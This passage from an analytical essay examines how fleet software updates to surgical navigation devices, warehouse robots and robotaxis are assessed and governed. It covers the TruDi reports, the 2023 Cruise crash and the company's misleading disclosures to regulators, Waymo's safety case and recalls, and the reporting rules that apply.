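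In TruDi's roughly three years on the market before the change, the FDA received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury, according to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). In roughly the next four years, it received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, including injuries to at least 10 people. Reports rose from about 3 a year to about 25. In several cases, TruDi allegedly misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were. Two patients who had strokes have sued, and one lawsuit alleges that the product was "arguably safer" before the change.

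These reports don't show that the AI caused any injury. The FDA had not confirmed them, and it warns that such reports often lack detail and that several may describe one incident. The counts also don't include the number of operations, so if surgeons used TruDi nine times as often after 2021, the rate per operation may not have changed. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the device, says there is no credible evidence of a causal link. Acclarent denies the allegations in both lawsuits, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1436* records its denial in one of them.

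TruDi isn't clear evidence about adaptation either. It guides the surgeon instead of moving instruments itself, and Reuters doesn't report that it learned during use. The change resembles a fleet update that adds a function. To find out whether the change made operations more dangerous, an investigator would need the complication rate per operation for each software version, adjusted for case difficulty.

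The Reuters investigation also reported more direct evidence on whether supervision keeps up. Researchers at three American universities linked 60 FDA-authorised AI devices to 182 recalls. They found that 43% of those recalls came within a year of authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. Early recalls suggest that checks before sale missed some faults, but they also show that someone found those faults and acted on them.

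The number of AI devices with FDA authorisation has doubled since 2022, and a unit that assesses them lost about 15 of its 40 AI scientists in 2025. Two former employees said some reviewers' workload had nearly doubled. The health department says it still applies the same rigorous standards and is recruiting. This is some of the best available support for the worry about pace, but it concerns a regulator's staffing and does not show whether the devices' benefits exceed their harms.

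### Robots that need help

The argument also rests on the assumption that a better policy earns value with every task. Suppose a robot makes 30 lifts an hour, and one lift in 30 needs two minutes of help from a worker who costs $30 an hour. The help costs $1 per robot-hour, which cancels the whole gain from version 8. Ando warns that published results often leave out this kind of labour, such as the work of an engineer who repeatedly restarts a robot with few reported collisions.

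Few public figures exist on interventions and downtime, and most come from manufacturers. In March 2026 Xiaomi published results from a humanoid that fitted nuts on its car assembly line for three hours. According to Live in the Future, it succeeded on both sides of the part in 90.2% of attempts and kept up with a 76-second cycle. Three hours at that pace is about 142 cycles, so the robot would have failed on at least one side about 14 times, or once every 13 minutes.

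IIoT World's *Humanoid Robots in Manufacturing* gives a much better figure for AGIBOT's G2, which ran for 140 hours on an electronics production line with a 99.9% success rate. The two robots did different jobs, so the figures don't show which policy is better. A success rate also doesn't measure how long each failure stopped the line or whether a person had to step in.

According to the same article, Agility's humanoid, Digit, has logged more than 65,000 operating hours at customers' sites. Even if nobody was hurt in that time and Digit had run a single software version throughout, the zero-failure rule would support only an upper limit of about one injury per 22,000 hours. None of these figures shows whether the robots' policies changed during the work.

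Data on abandoned pilots is no better. Deloitte's *Physical AI* reports that many organisations can't expand beyond a pilot, but gives no failure rate. It finds that only 3% of firms have integrated physical AI extensively into their operations, and that firms expect this to reach 18% within two years. It also recommends simulation and phased rollout to limit disruption, which is consistent with the warehouse calculation, though Deloitte sells advice on such projects. Some machines on factory floors aren't yet meant to produce much. humanoid.guide's *Humanoid deployments in 2026 favor Figure and Agility* quotes Elon Musk as saying in January 2026 that Tesla's Optimus was "not in usage in our factories in a material way".

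This evidence is too weak to settle whether risk grows faster than value, because nobody has published figures for both from the same fleet across several policy versions. But it shows that a company should measure the gain from an update as carefully as the risk. If version 8 saves 50 cents an hour instead of $1, releasing it immediately without rollback loses money when the fault probability is above 2%.

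### The cost of waiting

Delaying deployment can also lead to deaths if the machine is safer than what it replaces. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND modelled allowing automated cars on the road when they are 10% safer than the average human driver, compared with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. The earlier release could prevent thousands of deaths over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. In the long term, the earlier release saved more lives under every combination of conditions that Kalra and Groves explored.

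Deploying imperfect autonomous vehicles could save lives because so many people already die on the roads. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* quotes a 2016 speech that put American road deaths in the previous year at 35,200. If every driver were replaced by a machine that was 10% safer, about 3,500 fewer people would die each year. Waymo's crash record has since given this argument some support from real driving, which it lacked in 2017.

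The model still assumes that someone can tell when a car is 10% safer, and establishing that from deaths alone would take tens of billions of miles of driving. The policy is therefore easier to defend when a car appears far safer than a human driver than when it appears barely safer.

Warehouses face a similar trade-off. Suppose a traditional warehouse has 10 severe injuries a year and robots would cut this by 40%, as in the Amazon study. Each year of delay then means four severe injuries that robots would have prevented. The warehouse would also have to avoid the increase in minor injuries, for example by rotating tasks and setting realistic targets, as George Mason University suggests. The reduction in severe injuries is a reason to introduce robots, but it doesn't automatically justify a quick update to robots that already work there. If version 8 is postponed, the staff still have version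 7 and don't have to go back to heavy lifting.

But an update can also remove a hazard, in which case delaying it for a trial causes injuries as well as costing money. Suppose that version 7 drops damp cartons in a way that injures one person per 100,000 robot-hours, and that version 8 is meant to correct this. Running version 7 on 475 robots for another week adds 53,200 robot-hours and about 0.53 expected injuries, 12 times as many as the one-week trial prevented in the earlier comparison. On these numbers, a strict rule that every update must wait a week would cause injuries.

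The company can usually avoid this choice by restricting the robots first. It could stop them handling damp cartons on the day it discovers the hazard, then try version 8 on 25 robots while people move those cartons by hand. Waymo similarly restricted freeway driving in 2026 while it worked on the construction-zone fault. Its software correction began on 16 June, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). If the company can't separate the dangerous task from the rest of the work, it has to slow the robots or halt the fleet until the trial ends.

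## How two robotaxi operators governed change

A staged release or a rollback protects people only if someone with the authority to order it learns in time that it is needed. Governance means deciding who approves a release, who may stop the fleet, what the operator must report, and who checks the operator's work. In the warehouse, the safety manager might approve version 8, any shift manager might halt the robots, the company would report injuries to a labour inspectorate, and an outside assessor would review the safety case.

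Robotaxis offer the best public record of how well such arrangements work in practice. Cruise, then majority-owned by General Motors (GM), and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, both ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. Their vehicles don't learn while driving and change only through fleet updates.

### The collision of 2 October 2023

Philip Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) reconstructs the collision from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. At 9.29 pm, an empty Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light. A pedestrian had stepped into the crosswalk ahead against her signal. Cruise's software predicted that she would leave the car's lane in time, and the car sped up by 8 miles an hour during the 2.6 seconds she was in it. She then stopped in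 front of the Nissan, which hit her and threw her towards the Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her at 18.6 miles an hour, ran over her and stopped.

The car's collision detector classified this as a side impact. The software was designed to pull out of traffic after some collisions. A twentieth of a second after stopping, the car set off again with the pedestrian underneath and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour. It stopped there because her body made a wheel slip, which the software treated as a fault in the car's movement. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet. Remote staff in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already moving again.

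Exponent found no broken hardware or software. It concluded that the car had accurately tracked the pedestrian and the Nissan, and that the Nissan's driver caused the impact, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Koopman is more critical of the car, noting that its software intermittently lost track of the pedestrian in the last two seconds. The Nissan's driver was to blame for the first collision, but by Exponent's own calculation, the Cruise car would have avoided the second if it had braked as soon as the pedestrian entered its lane.

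The dragging is harder to excuse, because Exponent accepted that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before moving. Cruise had faced complaints about cars that blocked traffic and fire engines, which may have made its designers favour pulling over. Its cars had driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian, but that record gave almost no evidence of what they would do with a person underneath.

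### What Cruise told the regulators

Cruise then mishandled its response, a failure separate from the software's. Staff first classed the collision as minor and raised it to the highest level two hours later. They abandoned the company's incident plan because, one employee said, it was "too manually intensive". The chief executive described the event as extremely rare and kept the fleet running.

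In the report that Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed regulators on 3 October. Managers were preoccupied with news stories that blamed Cruise and left out the Nissan. They planned to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". Poor internet connections probably kept officials in three meetings from seeing the whole video, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The video played properly for San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials, who saw the dragging and asked about it.

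Cruise also omitted the dragging from written reports it sent to NHTSA one day and ten days after the crash. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. Cruise later admitted, in a deferred prosecution agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice, that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation.

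The law firm's more favourable finding deserves some caution, because its clients were Cruise and GM and it did not interview the regulators. Bryant Walker Smith (2024), a legal scholar, points out that the firm's report does not cover GM's internal discussions. The report's criticisms are more credible, because the firm was criticising its own client.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. Cruise then stopped driverless service everywhere and recalled 950 vehicles. It had developed an update that would have kept the car stationary. Eleven employees involved in the briefings left, and the company cut 24% of its workforce. In 2024 it agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA, $500,000 in the criminal case and $112,500 to the California commission.

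These penalties were small compared with the business Cruise lost. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the company since 2016. GM cited the cost and time of expanding the service and growing competition, so the crash can't account for the whole loss. Koopman thinks Cruise had to shut down operations arguably more because of its poor disclosure than because of the crash. That is plausible, since Cruise had a technical fix within a month, but the dragging alone would have given the DMV grounds for concern.

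### Waymo's published safety case

Waymo has published more about how it approves a release. Its 2023 paper *Building a Credible Case for Safety* makes "absence of unreasonable risk" its top-level claim and divides hazards into three layers. The architectural layer covers faults in the vehicle and its systems, the behavioural layer how the vehicle drives, and the operational layer includes remote assistance and passengers' conduct.

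A 2025 paper, *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, sets out Waymo's criteria for approving each software release, including predicted collision risk, tests of collision avoidance and compliance with road rules. In one kind of test, Waymo simulates a conflict and compares its software with a model of a human driver who is always attentive. In 2022 it reported that the model driver would have avoided 62.5% of a set of reconstructed fatal crashes in Arizona, and its own software 75%.

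This is a demanding comparison, but Waymo runs the tests itself and does not publish the pass marks for a release. Outsiders can therefore examine the method but cannot check whether a particular version passed. Waymo says that the German testing company TÜV SÜD audited its remote assistance programme in 2025. Such an audit can show that a company has suitable procedures and training, but it leaves open how often staff give a car the wrong answer.

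### The injury record

The American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Waymo claimed more than 170 million autonomous miles and a 13-fold reduction in crashes with serious or worse injuries. A 13-fold reduction means about 92% fewer such crashes than human drivers would have had.

The method is clearest in an earlier, peer-reviewed study by Waymo staff, which covered 56.7 million miles. They took Waymo's crashes from its reports to NHTSA and human crashes from police records in the same cities. They adjusted the human figures for unreported crashes and for the areas where Waymo drives most. Waymo's rate of serious-injury crashes was 85% lower than the human rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 99%. The interval is wide because such crashes are rare, but even its lower end means a lower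 rate for Waymo.

The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) provides a partial outside check. Its analysis of federal data found that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, but the crash rate per million miles fell.

Deaths remain harder to judge. Human drivers cause roughly one death per 100 million miles, and a fleet with the same rate would have an 18% chance of covering 170 million miles without causing any. The peer-reviewed study also excluded freeways, where Waymo only began offering rides in late 2025. And the total combines many software versions, so a dangerous recent release would barely change it.

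Koopman and Widen raise a different objection, that a driverless vehicle has to respect legal and ethical limits as well as achieve a good average safety record. A car that passes a school bus while children are boarding has broken an important rule even if nobody is hurt, but that trip counts as a success in the injury comparison.

### Recalls and what happened after the fixes

Waymo's school-bus fault shows how an update can make an old feature dangerous. The software already had a feature that kept cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, a release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. According to NHTSA's recall report, cars that had stopped for a school bus then sometimes calculated that they were in its way and drove past its extended stop arm. Testing the old feature and the new prediction method separately could have missed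 this fault.

On 30 October, 38 days after the first known event, Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to send out a correction ahead of the normal schedule. Every affected car had it by 17 November, and the company's Safety Board decided on 2 December to issue a recall. Police or other authorities had issued 12 citations by then.

The violations continued. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the NTSB, the federal accident investigator. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so human drivers don't set a high standard here. But the case shows that the safety argument has to cover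 the remote assistant as well as the software.

In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the school-bus remedy had worked. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo had finished installing it, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo says it has had no citations since March. That is encouraging but weak evidence, because a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it. By the zero-failure rule, Waymo would need 3,000 representative encounters without a violation to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 involves a violation.

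Waymo's software detected flooded roads but might only slow the car. NHTSA's recall report describes the same-day map and weather restrictions as an interim remedy meant to keep cars off faster roads when and where flooding was likely. The restrictions apparently did not keep every car away from deep water. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets.

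The freeway fault came back after a software correction. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that the Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving on 19 May, the day after the seven entries near San Francisco. The updated software was better at recognising construction zones and slowed down when it detected that the car might be in one. Waymo began to resume freeway service on 25 June.

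Waymo's cars then entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, which cites Waymo's filing with NHTSA. Waymo tightened its restrictions on 6 November, but three more cars entered closed lanes on 9 November. Two days later, California banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo also suspended freeway service in other states.

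Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that they cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. One concerns the closed freeway lanes, and the other follows a collision in May, when a car stopped for a police officer's hand signal, lost sight of the officer behind passing traffic, and drove on. Waymo finished correcting the second problem on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

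| Recall | Vehicles | Remedy | After the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, 2025 | 3,067 | Software update, completed 17 November 2025 | Violations continued, and NHTSA is examining the remedy |
| Flooded roads, 2026 | 3,791 | Weather and map restrictions from 20 April, with a final remedy still in development in May | Waymo paused service in two states in May |
| Freeway construction zones, June 2026 | 3,871 | Software update, completed 29 June | 11 entries into closed lanes in October and November |
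| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | Tighter restrictions by 11 November, with a software remedy in development | Freeway service suspended |
| Police hand signals, November 2026 | 4,488 | Software update, completed 6 November | Too recent to judge |

The repeated failures are a serious weakness in Waymo's safety case, even though it reported no collisions from the school-bus fault or the 11 entries into closed lanes. Waymo judged that its corrections were good enough to restore service, and it was wrong about freeways. Its defenders could still reasonably say that the recalls show a careful company correcting faults before they hurt anyone.

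### Who must report, and to whom

American rules focus on crashes. When a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report on 28 January. The child had minor injuries, and the agency opened an investigation.

A car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone doesn't trigger the same crash report, so NHTSA depended partly on other people's cameras to learn about near misses. It opened its school-bus investigation because of media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo's own monitoring had recorded an event almost four weeks earlier, but its engineers only later identified it as the first in the series.

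State regulators can act faster than a federal investigation, and California's can now act more precisely than they did against Cruise. Rules adopted in April 2026 let the DMV restrict part of a driverless service, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). Waymo therefore lost access to freeways but kept operating on city streets. A regulator may be more willing to intervene early if it doesn't have to close the whole service, and the operator loses less by being candid.

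### The United Nations regulation

A draft United Nations regulation on automated driving would make some of Waymo's voluntary practices compulsory. It would require a manufacturer to submit a safety case showing that the system poses no unreasonable risk, with a competent and careful human driver as the benchmark. Authorities would also audit the manufacturer's safety management system, which covers who makes safety decisions and how the company handles risks throughout the vehicle's life.

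After approval, the manufacturer would have to monitor its vehicles in service, report serious safety events promptly and submit regular summaries. UN Regulation 156 already requires carmakers to have an audited process for software updates and to determine whether an update affects an approved function.

The UN's working party on automated vehicles endorsed the draft in January 2026 and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations for a vote in June. A UN regulation takes at least six months to enter into force after adoption, so it could not have bound either company during these events. The United States is also not a party to the 1958 agreement under which such regulations apply. There is a parallel text for countries like the United States, but they would have to write it into national law.

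The regulation would probably have done little to prevent Cruise's silence, because Cruise already had a duty to report and broke it. It might have brought Waymo's school-bus violations to a regulator sooner, if the authorities counted them as reportable without a collision. Auditors reviewing the safety management system could also have asked what evidence Waymo required before it let cars return to freeways.

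### Cruise and Waymo against the five claims

The five claims that a safety case for an adaptive robot needs can be applied to both companies.

| Claim | Cruise in October 2023 | Waymo in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Cars drove well enough to get permits, but could mistake a person underneath for a side impact. | Strong injury record and a published method, but a release introduced the school-bus fault. |
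| Envelope | No independent control kept the car still after it had hit a possible pedestrian. | Restrictions failed to keep all cars out of closed freeway lanes. |
| Change | Cruise developed a correction but never restored its driverless taxi service. | Violations continued after two software corrections. |
| Monitoring | Remote staff saw the collision within seconds, but managers took hours to learn of the dragging. | Waymo detected events in service, but took more than five weeks to order the school-bus correction. |
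| Stopping | Managers kept the fleet running until the state intervened. | A committee restricted freeway driving within a day in May, but later let it resume too early. |

Waymo did much better than the other operator on stopping, and its reports to NHTSA are detailed enough for outsiders to find its mistakes. Its main weakness is the change claim. The warehouse company could learn from this by treating "the fault is fixed" as a claim that needs its own evidence. After correcting a fault that occurred near people, it would keep the old restriction until the new version had completed a set number of relevant encounters under supervision. Someone outside the team that wrote the correction would then decide whether to lift the restriction.

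### Robots in private workplaces

The warehouse company would have far less to report than either robotaxi operator. An American employer must tell the federal safety agency about a worker's death within eight hours, and about a hospital admission, an amputation or the loss of an eye within 24 hours. Most employers must also log lesser injuries. These rules don't require a report when a robot comes within centimetres of a worker, when its policy changes, or when staff have to rescue it 50 times a day. EU machinery law requires some record-keeping for the authorities, but it doesn't create a public list of near misses either.

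School-bus cameras recorded Waymo's cars, and a bystander called the emergency services after the Cruise collision. Few outsiders would see a failure inside a warehouse, where the witnesses work for the operator or its contractors and the operator usually owns the cameras. The operator could partly make up for this by giving workers' safety representatives the number of close approaches for each policy version and the right to halt the robots during an investigation.
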